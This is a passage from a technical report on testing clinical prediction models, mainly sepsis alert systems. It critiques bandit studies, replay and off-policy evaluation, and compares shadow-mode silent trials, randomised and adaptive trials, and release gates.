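| Thompson sampling | 0.6117 | 0.0548 |
| Best score on validation data | 0.5995 | 0.0649 |
| Always the newest model | 0.5915 | 0.0523 |

In McClendon and colleagues' results, A/B testing performed best on the census data, which contradicts their conclusion that epsilon-greedy matched or exceeded the top method on both datasets. Their A/B test runs both models on the same cases, which a hospital could do without showing anyone the second model's output.

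Epsilon-greedy's overall win on the fraud data depends on a single chunk, where it scored 0.0858 against 0.0560 for validation-based selection. It won three of the six chunks and lost the other three. Without that one chunk, validation-based selection has a slightly higher simple average, 0.0698 against 0.0690. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The researchers also overfitted the fraud models on purpose, and only the early ones worked well on new data, which favours any strategy that settles on an early model and keeps using it. They used different exploration settings for the two datasets and apparently different batch sizes for different strategies, so tuning may explain some of the ranking.

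Epsilon-greedy was more stable than A/B testing on the census data. A/B testing's score fell from 0.71 in the first scored chunk to 0.61 in the last, while epsilon-greedy's stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and was higher in the last two chunks. But at ε = 0.1 epsilon-greedy hardly switched models, and one model handled most of the batches, so its stability probably came from keeping that model rather than from exploring.

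Another problem is the reward, which is 1 only when a score rises. The paper gives two versions of it. In one, the policy compares a model's score on the current batch with its score on the previous batch, so a model whose score is excellent but constant gets no reward. A model that alternates between 0.50 and 0.60 gets a reward of 1 on every second batch, so its reward averages 0.5 and the policy ranks it above the steady model.

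Real scores fluctuate, which helps the steady model a little. If its scores vary only by chance, each batch has a roughly even chance of beating the one before. But the same is true of a steadily poor model, so this reward hardly differs between the two.

In the other version, the policy compares the current score with that of whichever model handled the previous batch. A good model usually gets a reward of 1 when it takes over from a weak one, and a weak model usually gets 0 when it takes over from a good one. A consistently good model can then get higher rewards than the others, even though its quality gives it no advantage when it also handled the previous batch. If the experiments used this version, that might explain how epsilon-greedy found the best fraud model. A hospital would do better to use the score itself as the reward.

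*Sepsyn-OLCP* (Zhou, Beyah and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for sepsis that chooses which model to use for each patient. It calculates an interval for each model's likely reward on the next patient. It identifies the model with the highest upper limit and the model with the smallest possible shortfall against its rivals, and uses whichever has the wider interval. The data came from intensive care units in three hospitals. The researchers trained the models on 1,000 septic and 1,000 non-septic patients and tested the system on 250 of each.

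The study's main result is an improvement in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random septic case above a random non-septic one. A neural network alone scored 0.649, and a pool of five models that included it scored 0.736. But XGBoost, another model in the pool, scored 0.717 alone, so replacing the neural network with XGBoost would have achieved more than three-quarters of the gain.

The results look worse on measures of the alerts themselves. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the utility score from the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, which accounts for the timing of alerts. A single decision tree scored 0.080, and no pool beat it. The five-model pool with the AUROC of 0.736 scored 0.045. Zhou and colleagues' claim that individual models cannot compete with pools may be fair for AUROC, but it is wrong for utility.

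Their test sample also differs from a real ward because half of the patients had sepsis. In such a sample, a model with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-alert rate of 10% would be correct in 89% of its alerts. At the invented hospital, where 5% of encounters involve sepsis, it would be correct in only 31%. Accuracy can also mislead. The random forest alone had an accuracy of 0.89 but an F-measure of zero, which means that it raised essentially no correct alerts. Its accuracy was high because the software scores patients hour by hour, and most hours count as non-septic.

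### A simulator that shares the policy's assumptions

In *Personalized Glucose Management With AI*, Hotta, Kytö and colleagues (2026) tried their policy on virtual people and then a simplified version on real people. The policy recommends one of 60 combinations of a carbohydrate limit for a meal and a minimum walk afterwards. The reward is meant to be higher when a person's glucose rises less in the 90 minutes after starting the meal. With probability ε, the policy draws a whole batch of recommendations at random. Otherwise it repeats the recommendation with the highest predicted reward.

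Each of ten virtual users completed ten batches of six meals. The researchers compared ε values of 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. Less exploration gave more reward, and with ε = 0.01 the policy came close to the theoretical maximum. The first batch used preset recommendations, so the policy could explore in only nine batches. At ε = 0.01, about 91% of such runs contain no random batch, so the best-performing policy barely explored.

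The simulator produced each user's behaviour and glucose with the same equations that the policy used to predict them, plus some noise. The policy also started with a slightly noisy version of each user's true habits, and with the true average and spread of the glucose parameters. Without this starting information, the reward at ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.2 dropped in the second batch, and some parameter estimates didn't improve with more data. The best value of ε therefore depended on how much information the designers gave the policy in advance. The simulation can't show how well the policy would work for a person whose body doesn't follow the equations.

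In the test on people, six healthy researchers from two Finnish universities received preset recommendations for six days. The policy then updated once and gave them personalised recommendations for three more days. The average reward rose from 0.65 to 0.80, or 23% (P = 0.04), and five of the six improved. Average carbohydrate intake at the meal fell from 60.5 to 39.1 grams, and average walking time rose from 14.0 to 18.8 minutes.

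Hotta and colleagues set ε to 0 in this test, so epsilon-greedy exploration never took place. All participants went through the two phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group, so part of the change may reflect practice or attention. They were free to ignore the advice, and none had diabetes. A patient on insulin who suddenly eats much less carbohydrate can develop dangerously low glucose, and a reward based only on how far glucose rises would not reflect this. Hotta and colleagues call their results preliminary and ask for longer trials in patients with diabetes.

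### Why a replay cannot show harm

Suppose a replay reaches the stored record of a woman with sepsis. Her doctors gave her antibiotics at 2 p.m., and she recovered.

1. The policy makes an exploratory decision and draws the weakest model.
2. That model gives her a low score and raises no alert.
3. The software finds sepsis in her record and gives the model a reward of 0.
4. The replay moves on to the next patient. In the record, she still got antibiotics at 2 p.m. and still recovered.

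If the system withholds an alert in live use, before doctors have decided on treatment, they might start antibiotics later and the patient might die. A replay of past cases can't produce that death, because the patient's treatment ended before the replay was run. The system's choices affect only its score, so the number of deaths is the same with ε = 0 as with ε = 1. For the same reason, a replay can't show that an earlier alert would have saved someone.

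A replay also counts an alert as false when the alert helped prevent the event it predicted. If the hospital was already using model A, the replay penalises A for these alerts and rewards a model that would not have issued them.

A replay is still useful for finding software faults, seeing how quickly a policy settles, and counting who would get which model. With prediction models, the researchers can also run every candidate on every stored patient, and a replay that reveals only the chosen model's result discards most of that information. Suppose the weakest of five models has a fault that affects 1 patient in 1,000. With ε = 0.1, it scores about 60 of 3,000 stored admissions, and the chance that these include at least one affected patient is 6%. If it scores all 3,000, the chance is 95%.

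### What the simulations left out

To support live use, a simulation would need to include at least five things that a plain replay lacks: treatment that changes in response to the model's output, outcomes that arrive late or never, the behaviour of the people who see the output, drift, and rare severe cases. The studies cover them as follows.

| Study | Treatment or health responds | Late or missing outcomes | Behaviour of users | Drift | Rare severe cases |
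| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Multi Armed Bandit Based Adaptive Model Selection for Clinical AI Governance* | No | Late outcomes | Not described | Not described | Penalties for unsafe errors |
| University of Oxford | No | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| McClendon and colleagues | No patients | No | No | Yes | Rare fraud, no measure of severity |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
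| Hotta and colleagues, virtual users | Yes, by equation | No | Patients only, by equation | No | No |
| Hotta and colleagues, six people | Yes | No | Patients only | No | No |

None of them describes a clinician who sees a score and decides whether to act on it, which is probably the most serious gap for sepsis.

A simulation that delivers each outcome at once can hide how much delay matters. If the reward depends on whether patients are alive after 30 days, the invented hospital's policy will have scored about 1,650 patients before it has a result for any survivor. Under the schedule ε = min(1, 100/t), ε would by then have fallen to about 0.06, and the policy would have made about 380 of its 630 exploratory decisions for the year. The simulated policy would learn from outcomes throughout this period, when a policy on a ward would still have no results for survivors.

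Missing outcomes are harder to handle than late ones. If a patient moves to another hospital, the outcome that would show whether the score was right may never reach the policy. The sickest patients may be the most likely to transfer, in which case a model that fails on them will look more accurate than it is.

### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

Treatment choice poses a further problem, because the record has no result for a treatment that the patient didn't get. Researchers therefore turn to off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would have done from data collected under an old one. A basic version, importance sampling, weights the recorded rewards:

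estimated value = (1/n) × Σ r × (p_new / p_old)

Here n is the number of patients, r is a patient's reward, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old policies give her the option she received.

The same formula works for models. To estimate how the weakest sepsis model would perform on all patients, the hospital gives each of the 400 patients the model scored a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and everyone else a weight of 0. The estimate is right on average, but weighting adds no information about patients the model never scored, so the sensitivity estimate still depends on 20 septic patients and has a standard error of about 0.11.

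The weights multiply over a series of decisions. Suppose a treatment plan involves ten decisions, and the old policy chose between two options at random each time. A patient's record then matches a given new plan on all ten decisions with probability 1/1,024, so only about 20 of 20,000 records would count. In ordinary care p_old is also unknown, so researchers have to estimate it from what doctors did. If doctors gave more fluid to patients who looked ill in ways the record doesn't capture, researchers may wrongly attribute those patients' deaths to the fluid.

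Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick built a simulator for *EpiCare*, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. In the simulator, treatments change the chances that a virtual patient moves between disease states, goes into remission or has an adverse event. The researchers tested five learning algorithms and five common methods of off-policy evaluation. Because the patients were simulated, they could check the evaluation methods' estimates against the truth, and several methods failed to give adequate estimates. On real records, where the right answer is unknown, the same failure could easily go unnoticed.

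Researchers have continued to use the benchmark. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) reports averages over eight versions of the simulator, each with a different invented disease, and warns that the benchmark does not replace clinical validation.

Results on real records can depend heavily on how researchers set up the evaluation. *Position* (2024) describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The performance of treatment algorithms varied significantly with the evaluation metric and with how researchers represented care as a sequence of states and actions. Random baselines sometimes did better than the trained algorithms. A single favourable estimate is therefore weak evidence unless it holds under other reasonable evaluation choices.

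Even the order of events can be wrong. In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Tang, Parbhoo and colleagues examined how studies of sepsis treatment divide records into time windows. Many studies pair a summary of a patient's vital signs over a window with the treatment from the same window. The summary may therefore include measurements taken hours after the treatment started. The algorithm then learns as if doctors had chosen a drug in response to blood pressure that the drug had already changed.

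Emory University reports that the error affected 80% of the papers the researchers examined, and Tang acknowledges that his own earlier work had it too. An algorithm with this flaw would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states, yet it would still score well if the test data had the same misalignment. The remedy is to shift the treatments back by one step, so that each follows the measurements that came before it. In the researchers' simulations, the flawed algorithm left mortality unchanged, while the corrected one reduced it by 8–10%. Because that reduction was simulated, it is better evidence of how much the error matters than of how many lives the correction would save.

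A replay of sepsis alerts could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the software summarises the hours from 8 a.m. to noon but records the model's alert as if it came at 8 a.m. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered a blood test at 11, the model can use that order to "predict" sepsis three hours earlier. The policy would then tend to favour the candidate model that relies most on such clues, which might be among the weakest in live use.

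### Tests before a live trial

A hospital that receives simulation results in support of a live trial should check that they meet these conditions:

- The simulation runs the policy planned for the ward, with the same formula, ε, candidates, reward and frequency of draws. Good results for action elimination or Thompson sampling are not results for epsilon-greedy.
- Each score uses only data that staff would have had at that moment. One check is to withhold the most recent hours of data and run the simulation again. A very sharp fall in performance suggests that the model was relying on the doctors' reactions.
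- The reward ranks artificial models correctly. The researchers can add one model that never raises an alert, one that is erratic and one that is steadily good, and see whether the good one takes the lead.
- The comparison includes the best single model, and also a plain side-by-side test of all the candidates. The researchers choose their settings on earlier data and report results on later data that they haven't used. They repeat the run with many different random draws and show the worst runs as well as the average.
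- Some outcomes arrive late and some never arrive. At least one model gets worse partway through, and the report states how many patients that model scores before the policy abandons it.
- The results show missed cases for each model and each group of patients, with the most severely ill counted separately.
- The simulation includes clinicians who respond to alerts, and the researchers vary how often staff overlook a patient when no alert appears. For sepsis, a range from 8% to 70% would cover the experimental results on unsafe doses and missed ultrasound findings. The case for a trial has to hold at 70%.
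- Any off-policy estimate comes from a method that has already passed a test with a known answer, such as predicting the result of a completed randomised trial from ordinary records of similar patients.
- Before running the simulation, the researchers write down which results would count against a live trial.

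## Deciding whether exploration on patients is needed

A policy can pass all these tests in simulation even if the hospital doesn't need to choose models at random. At the invented hospital, exploration causes about 13.4 extra missed cases of sepsis a year. That harm is justified only if the hospital can't get the same information more safely, and for most prediction models it can.

### Scoring every model on every patient

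The decision depends first on whether the hospital would learn a patient's outcome regardless of which model's score the clinician saw. It would if doctors eventually confirm or rule out sepsis in every patient. The hospital can then run all five models on every patient and show staff only the leading model's score. This is shadow mode, which many researchers call a silent trial.

| One year at the invented hospital | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Shadow mode |
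| --- | --- | --- |
| Septic patients scored by each alternative | 20 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the second model's sensitivity | 0.089 | 0.013 |
| Standard error of its gap to the leader | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Extra missed cases from exploration | 13.4 | 0 |

The true gap between the leader and the second model is 0.05. After a year of exploration, the standard error is nearly twice the gap, so the hospital can't tell which model is better. In shadow mode, the gap is about three standard errors. Exploration would take 50 years to give each alternative model 1,000 septic patients.

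These figures for the gap assume that the models' errors are independent. If the models tend to miss the same patients, shadow mode estimates the gap even more precisely, because it runs the models on the same people and only the cases where they disagree affect the estimate. Showing staff the score of a randomly chosen model would add almost nothing to the estimate of accuracy.

### What silent trials have found

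*STEP* (2026) cites a recent review that found 75 silent trials of medical AI in 16 countries. The model doesn't change during a silent trial.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe how their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On stored images, it had an AUROC of 0.90. On 523 kidneys from new patients, between August and December 2020, it labelled every kidney as obstructed and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

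The team first suspected that the new patients were different, since they were younger and more of the obstructions were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the new images were PNG files, while the original ones were JPEGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

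A replay of the original records could not have revealed this fault, because all the images in them were in the right format. Exploration would have revealed it, but only by showing clinicians false alarms. Some infants might then have had an invasive test with a catheter and a radioactive tracer.

The quality of silent trials varies a lot. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), no formal guidelines exist for them, and some of the trials its researchers reviewed used measures with no clinical value. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model is ready just because it has been through a silent trial. The hospital needs to see the model's missed cases and false alerts at the threshold that staff will use.

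The length of a silent evaluation also matters. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers systems that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate. Their silent evaluations lasted between two weeks and ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. At the invented hospital, 4.4 months would include about 367 septic patients, enough to reject the weakest model but probably not to tell the best two apart. Only two of the groups in the review used the same performance measures before and after going live, so there is little evidence on how well results from silent evaluation predict results in live use.

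### When the alert changes the outcome

Shadow mode works less well when the model on the screen influences the result that the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose the models predict septic shock, and 100 patients will go into shock unless staff treat them early.

1. The leader is on the screen and raises an alert for 85 of them.
2. Early treatment prevents shock in 40% of those 85, or 34 patients.
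3. The other 66 go into shock. The leader flagged 51 of them and missed 15.
4. The leader's measured sensitivity is 51/66, or 0.77, although its true sensitivity is 0.85.

A shadow model with a true sensitivity of 0.80 and independent errors would still have a measured sensitivity of 0.80, because nobody acted on its alerts. The shadow model is worse than the leader but now looks better, because 34 of the leader's successes have dropped out of the count. If the two models mostly flag the same patients, successes drop out of the shadow model's count too, and the ranking may not reverse.

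To correct this, the hospital has to compare what happens to patients under each model, and random assignment gives the cleanest comparison. With the leader on the screen, 66 of the 100 patients go into shock, compared with 68 if the other model were shown. A trial would need roughly 8,700 such patients per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even if all 1,000 septic patients a year were of this kind, and the hospital split them evenly between the two models, the trial would take about 17 years. At 20 patients a year, exploration would take more than 400 years.

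The weakest model is much easier to detect, because 82 of the 100 patients would go into shock under it, so about 114 patients per model would be enough. But shadow mode would already have exposed a model with a sensitivity of 0.45, so there is no good reason to show its output to anyone. A more useful trial would compare the best model with no model, because that difference is probably larger than the difference between two good models.

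Selective testing can bias the results in the other direction. Suppose staff order blood tests for everyone the leader flags, and those tests confirm sepsis in 85 of 100 septic patients. Doctors diagnose nine of the remaining 15 on their own, and nobody diagnoses the other six. The record contains 94 cases, so the leader's measured sensitivity is 0.90 instead of 0.85. If a shadow model flagged the six patients whom everyone missed, those alerts would be counted as false.

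The hospital can reduce this bias without exploring. Experts can review the charts of a random sample of patients whom the leading model did not flag, or staff can offer those patients a blood test. An extra blood test is a much smaller intervention than a random choice of model.

Shadow mode also can't show what clinicians do with an alert. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) sensibly proposes using silent running to measure delays, missing data and performance at each stage of care, and a separate comparison to measure the benefit of alerts that trigger action and the unnecessary work they cause. The paper also proposes measuring how many first alerts come before clinicians recognise the problem. An alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics may count as correct, but it does the patient little good. Shadow mode suits this measurement because the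 hidden alert can't have prompted the doctor.

### The case for exploring

The case for exploration is stronger when the hospital sees a result only for the option it used. This is always true of treatments, and it can be true of models when their alerts change the outcome.

Suppose the hospital has two models and gets results only for the one it displays. Model A has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and model B has 0.85. Each has scored five septic patients, of whom A detected four and B three. Although B is better, it has a 16% chance of detecting three or fewer of its first five.

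A policy that never explores now uses A. A's average settles near 0.80 while B's stays at 0.60, so the policy never uses B to score another patient. Because of that unlucky start, the policy misses about 50 extra cases a year for as long as it runs.

With ε = 0.1 and two candidates, B would score 5% of patients, including 50 septic patients a year. If it caught 85% of them, its average would reach 0.80 after 20 more septic patients, or about five months. Once B had taken over, exploration would send 50 septic patients a year to A and add 2.5 missed cases, far fewer than the 50 that switching to B would avoid. But in shadow mode B would score 20 septic patients in about a week, so this is a strong argument for exploration only if shadow mode can't supply the results.

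Drift strengthens the argument, because a ranking that was right last year may be wrong now. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) review several cases in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*. Models that predicted deaths in hospital from Maryland discharge records worked for over a year before they needed retraining. Five models of cardiac surgery risk got worse between 2012 and 2019. Seven models of acute kidney injury still ranked patients well after nine years, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched the actual rates. After that kind of drift, an alert threshold fixed at 0.6 would correspond to a different actual risk.

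The review documents declines in model performance, but not worse models overtaking better ones. Still, models that decline at different speeds can change rank, and a policy that only ever uses the top-ranked model would not detect the change. Keeping the other models in shadow mode permanently would reveal most such changes, provided the outcomes remain visible.

### Using the data that exploration produces

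Exploration also produces better data than ordinary care because the software can record each patient's assignment probability, which researchers have to estimate in ordinary care. Analysts can use the recorded probabilities to correct for how the policy selected patients.

They do need to correct for it, because plain averages from an adaptive policy can be biased. Take a model that is right 80% of the time. The policy tries it on one patient and uses it for a second only if the first call was right. The possible results are:

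- wrong the first time, for an average of 0 (probability 0.20)
- right and then wrong, for an average of 0.5 (probability 0.16)
- right both times, for an average of 1 (probability 0.64)

The expected average is 0.72, not 0.80, because a model that starts badly is not used on more patients and its average stays low. A model that starts well is used on more patients, and their results bring its average back down.

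Now suppose the policy uses the model for the second patient with probability 0.95 after a correct call and 0.05 after a wrong one. Importance sampling divides the second reward by whichever probability applied, and counts it as 0 if the policy used another model. The expected mean of the two terms is then 0.80. This correction would be impossible if the probability after a wrong call were zero, so exploration is useful here. But the estimate is noisy, because a correct call that follows a wrong one counts 20 times.

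Ordinary confidence intervals have a similar problem. In *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran 20,000 simulations of 100 decisions among three options. Under both epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, the standard t-statistic for the policy's average reward did not follow its usual distribution. A hospital that relied on that statistic could conclude too often that its policy beats the baseline.

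Their remedy is to fit a simulator to the recorded rewards, run the policy in it many times, and include the uncertainty about the simulator in the confidence interval. This worked in synthetic tests and in a test based on a trial of payments for answering phone surveys in Uganda. The method still needs enough exploration in the original data, and it estimates only the average reward, which is less than a clinical trial measures.

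### When a greedy policy learns enough

A hospital may not need to assign options at random, even if it sees results only for the option it chooses. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) show in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that differences between patients can make random exploration unnecessary. If one option looks better for older patients and another for younger ones, a greedy policy uses both and continues to learn about both.

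In their setting, each patient has a list of features X, and each option i has an unknown list of weights βᵢ. The reward is Xᵀβᵢ plus random noise. The greedy policy estimates the weights from past results and uses the option with the highest predicted reward. The main condition, which they call covariate diversity, is that for every vector u:

λ_min(E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]) ≥ λ₀ > 0

The vector u divides the patients into two groups, and the term 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only one of them. The matrix summarises the features of the patients in that group. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is positive if those patients still provide information about every combination of features.

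With two options, the greedy policy divides patients in this way. It uses option 1 when Xᵀ(β̂₁ − β̂₂) ≥ 0 and option 2 otherwise, where hats mark current estimates. Under covariate diversity, both groups include patients the policy can learn from, however wrong its estimates are. The policy's regret then grows as slowly as that of the best exploring algorithms.

The guarantee depends on several other conditions:

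- There are only two options. With three or more, one of them may look best for nobody, and the policy then stops learning about it.
- Patients arrive independently from the same population, so there is no drift.
- The rewards follow the linear formula, or a related one such as logistic regression.
- Features and weights are bounded. For the fastest learning, there also can't be too many patients for whom the options are almost tied.

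Without covariate diversity, or with more than two options, the greedy policy succeeds only with some probability. When it fails, it can keep choosing a worse option indefinitely, and its regret then grows linearly.

The sepsis models are a poor fit because there are five of them and the leader is better for everyone by roughly the same amount. A linear formula represents such an advantage with a constant feature, which has the same value for every patient. Covariate diversity fails whenever the feature list includes a constant, because some choice of u then leaves no patients on the chosen side. A and B in the earlier example have no other features, so one unlucky start was enough to trap the greedy policy.

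Bastani and colleagues also propose an algorithm called Greedy-First for people who don't know whether the condition holds. It starts without exploration and repeatedly tests whether its estimates are improving fast enough. If the test indicates that the patients given an option have not been varied enough, the algorithm switches to a standard exploring method. The researchers point out that the user could instead discard that option and continue without exploration.

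This would suit a hospital better than a permanent ε, because the test gives staff a specific moment and reason to ask for permission to explore. There is also some evidence that greedy policies do well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a study of 524 public datasets in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit methods on more than 400. But a greedy policy only avoids giving patients a model already estimated to be worse, so it doesn't protect them when the model with the best estimate is in fact bad.

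### Fixed trials and rapid tests

A fixed randomised trial assigns patients with constant probabilities until it reaches a planned size. Its results can be analysed with standard statistics, and patients' exposure has a planned end. The main drawback is that later patients don't benefit from earlier results unless the trial stops early. Such trials are expensive but feasible. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 of them in a search up to November 2023, and 70 reported positive results. Publication bias may explain some of that success rate.

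NYU Langone Health in New York runs quicker and cheaper tests as part of ordinary operations. In *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing*, Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019) describe ten projects completed in one year by a team that cost less than $350,000 annually. One project compared versions of an alert that prompts doctors to help patients stop smoking, over four weeks and 15,353 office visits. The best version told doctors they could bill for the advice, and the team estimated that using it everywhere would lead to prescriptions for another 1,842 patients a year.

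Another project failed to find a difference between two versions of a flu vaccination alert for nurses. The team had randomised by patient, and because each nurse cared for several patients, almost every nurse saw both versions. The team randomised the smoking alert by practice instead. An epsilon-greedy policy that draws a model for each patient would mix models in the same way, so a nurse's experience with one could affect their response to another. Drawing a model for each ward would reduce the mixing but expose a whole ward to a weak model.

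Horwitz and colleagues limit the method to frequent events with short-term outcomes that the hospital already records. They use it to increase the uptake of accepted practice, and say that tests of whether a clinical intervention is safe or effective should be clinical trials. Under that rule, a hospital could test two displays of the same sepsis score, but a comparison of models that may miss different patients looks much more like a trial of safety. (Whether either one counts as research is a separate question.)

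A later NYU Langone project, *Program to safely reduce VTE prophylaxis best practice alert firings*, tested a clot-prevention alert that went to fewer members of staff. There were 80 fewer alerts a day and no increase in clots. The reduction in alerts is convincing because alerts are common, but clots are much rarer, so a short test could easily miss a small increase.

### Response-adaptive trials

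A response-adaptive trial changes the assignment probabilities as results come in, much as a bandit algorithm does, but under a trial protocol. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, argues that treating patients well during a trial matters as much as treating them well afterwards. His smallest example has two treatments and four patients, and initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

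The first patient gets treatment 1. The second patient gets it too if it works, and treatment 2 if it fails. If treatment 1 works once and then fails, both treatments have an expected success rate of one half, but treatment 2 is the better choice for the third patient because the result will help to choose the fourth patient's treatment. The expected success rate over the four patients is 5/9, or 0.556, compared with 0.5 for any plan that ignores the results. With 100 patients it rises to 0.649.

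The gain is that large partly because the two success rates differ by about 0.33 on average under Berry's starting assumption. The best two sepsis models differ by 0.05, so adapting would help far less. The example also assumes that each patient's result arrives before the next patient does.

A 1985 trial in Michigan is a warning about adapting too fast. It tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs, in newborns with severe respiratory failure. A treatment became more likely to be used for the next infant after each success and less likely after each failure. The first infant got ECMO and survived, and the second got conventional treatment and died. The other ten got ECMO and survived, which left only one conventionally treated infant for comparison.

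The trial therefore had only one infant in its comparison group. If one of the twelve infants had been certain to die under either treatment, it would have had a 1 in 12 chance of being the one on conventional treatment. The design protected infants in the trial, but it produced so little evidence that many doctors remained unconvinced, and more infants died on conventional treatment in later trials.

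Assigning a minimum share of patients to the comparison group reduces this risk. Berry describes ASTIN, a stroke trial that tested 15 doses of a drug and always assigned at least 20% of patients to placebo. The algorithm assigned higher and higher doses because the lower ones seemed to have no effect. The trial stopped for lack of benefit after randomising 966 of a planned maximum of 1,300 patients. It could have stopped sooner, but its rules first required 90-day results from 500 patients.

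### Learning in simulation when to retrain

If the problem is that the leading model gets worse over time, the hospital may need to retrain it rather than switch to another model. *AMUSE* (Chislett, Vallejos and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning when to retrain. The method generates many artificial histories in which the link between patients' features and outcomes drifts. In each history, a reinforcement-learning policy decides at every time step whether to retrain the model. Its reward is the gain in accuracy minus a penalty for retraining. The policy therefore has some training in when an update is worthwhile before it is used on live data.

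Chislett and colleagues tested it on 50 simulated histories of 500 time steps each. In the harder version, they deliberately gave the method a wrong picture of the drift. With a cost of 0.05 per update, the total utility (accuracy added up over all the steps, minus update costs) was:

| Strategy | Total utility |
| --- | --- |
| AMUSE, still learning after deployment | 337.6 |
| AMUSE, fixed after training | 336.9 |
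| HDDM, a standard drift detector | 335.2 |
| Evenly spaced updates | 330.1 |
| Retraining at every step | 318.4 |
| Never retraining | 263.8 |

The standard errors of the top three are about 1, so AMUSE's lead over the drift detector is small and uncertain. Most of the benefit came simply from retraining. But the drift detector needed about 58 updates, compared with 26 for AMUSE, which matters if each new version has to go through a safety evaluation.

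AMUSE doesn't choose which model a patient gets, so it can't replace a comparison between candidates. It has also never run on real patient data, and its simulation has no clinicians whose actions change the outcomes. In a hospital, each retrained model should run in shadow mode before anyone sees its scores.

### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Method |
| --- | --- |
| The hospital learns every patient's diagnosis, whichever model staff see | Shadow mode for all candidates |
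| Staff order tests mainly for patients whom the leader flags | Shadow mode, plus chart review or tests for a random sample of the others |
| Alerts change treatment and therefore the outcome | Shadow mode to remove weak models, then a fixed randomised trial that compares patients' outcomes |
| The question is how to word or display an alert, and the relevant outcome is common and quick | A rapid randomised test, by ward or practice |
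| The hospital sees results only for the option it used, and different options suit different patients | Greedy-First, with human approval before it starts to explore |
| Several treatments are in question and results arrive quickly | A response-adaptive trial with a minimum share for the comparison group |
| The leader's performance declines over time | Permanent shadow mode for the alternatives, and retraining when drift appears |
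| The hospital sees results only for the option it used, rankings may change, and a one-off trial would soon be out of date | Epsilon-greedy, if the hospital can limit the harm of each draw |

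## Restricting which models and patients the random draw can reach

The harm from a random draw depends on which models it can pick and which patients it can affect, and a hospital can restrict both before it turns the policy on. The first step is to restrict the list of candidate models, because the draw can't expose patients to a model that isn't on the list.

### A minimum standard for entry

At the invented hospital, the model with a sensitivity of 0.45 accounts for 8 of the 13.4 extra missed cases a year. A minimum sensitivity of 0.75 would exclude that model and the one at 0.70. The leader at 0.85 would remain, along with two alternatives at 0.80 and 0.78, which trail it by 0.05 and 0.07. With ε still at 0.1 and K reduced to 3, exploration would add 20,000 × 0.05 × (0.1/3) × 0.12 = 4 missed cases a year.

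The floor doesn't reduce the number of exploratory decisions, so each remaining alternative gets 667 encounters instead of 400. If one of them has an unnoticed fault, more patients will be exposed to it. Lowering ε to 0.06 returns each alternative to 400 encounters and reduces the extra missed cases to 2.4.

The lower 95% confidence limit of a model's sensitivity, not just the point estimate, should have to reach the 0.75 floor. If a model's true sensitivity is exactly 0.75, its point estimate has about an even chance of reaching the floor, but its lower limit has only about a 2.5% chance. This stricter test takes longer to pass. Even if the third model's measured sensitivity is exactly 0.78, it needs about 730 septic patients in shadow mode before its lower limit reaches 0.75, which takes almost nine months. After 4.4 months, the average length of the silent evaluations described earlier,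 its lower limit would be about 0.74, so it would still be excluded and the leader would have only one alternative.

The data should come from the hospital's own patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, reports that the widely deployed Epic Sepsis Model had a sensitivity of 33% in independent validation, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. The entry standard needs a limit on false alerts as well as a minimum sensitivity. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* describes one sepsis model with a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 98%, and another with 90% and 64%. A minimum sensitivity alone would admit the second model, which raises a false alert for 36% of patients without sepsis. The standard should apply to a model with a fixed alert threshold, because moving the threshold changes both sensitivity and specificity.

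The same check has to cover important patient groups, which are smaller. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 septic patients take drugs that suppress the immune system, and a candidate catches 64 of them. Its sensitivity in this group is 0.80, but the lower limit is about 0.71. If it kept catching the same share, it would need three years of data for its lower limit to clear the floor. The hospital can keep its standard and still admit the candidate for other patients, while always using the leader for this group. The leader catches 68 of the 80 and has a lower limit of about 0.77.

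### AEGIS, a worked release gate

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, set out rules for deciding whether a hospital may release each retrained version of a medical model. They tried the rules on a sepsis model, using the records of 20,336 intensive-care patients. They set aside 4,067 of these patients as a fixed test set and never trained on them. The software checks the rules in this order:

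- **Reject** if sensitivity on the test set is below 0.65.
- **Clinical review** if sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
- **Conditional approval**, which means release with closer monitoring, if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 or there are concerns such as unequal performance across groups.
- **Approve** otherwise.

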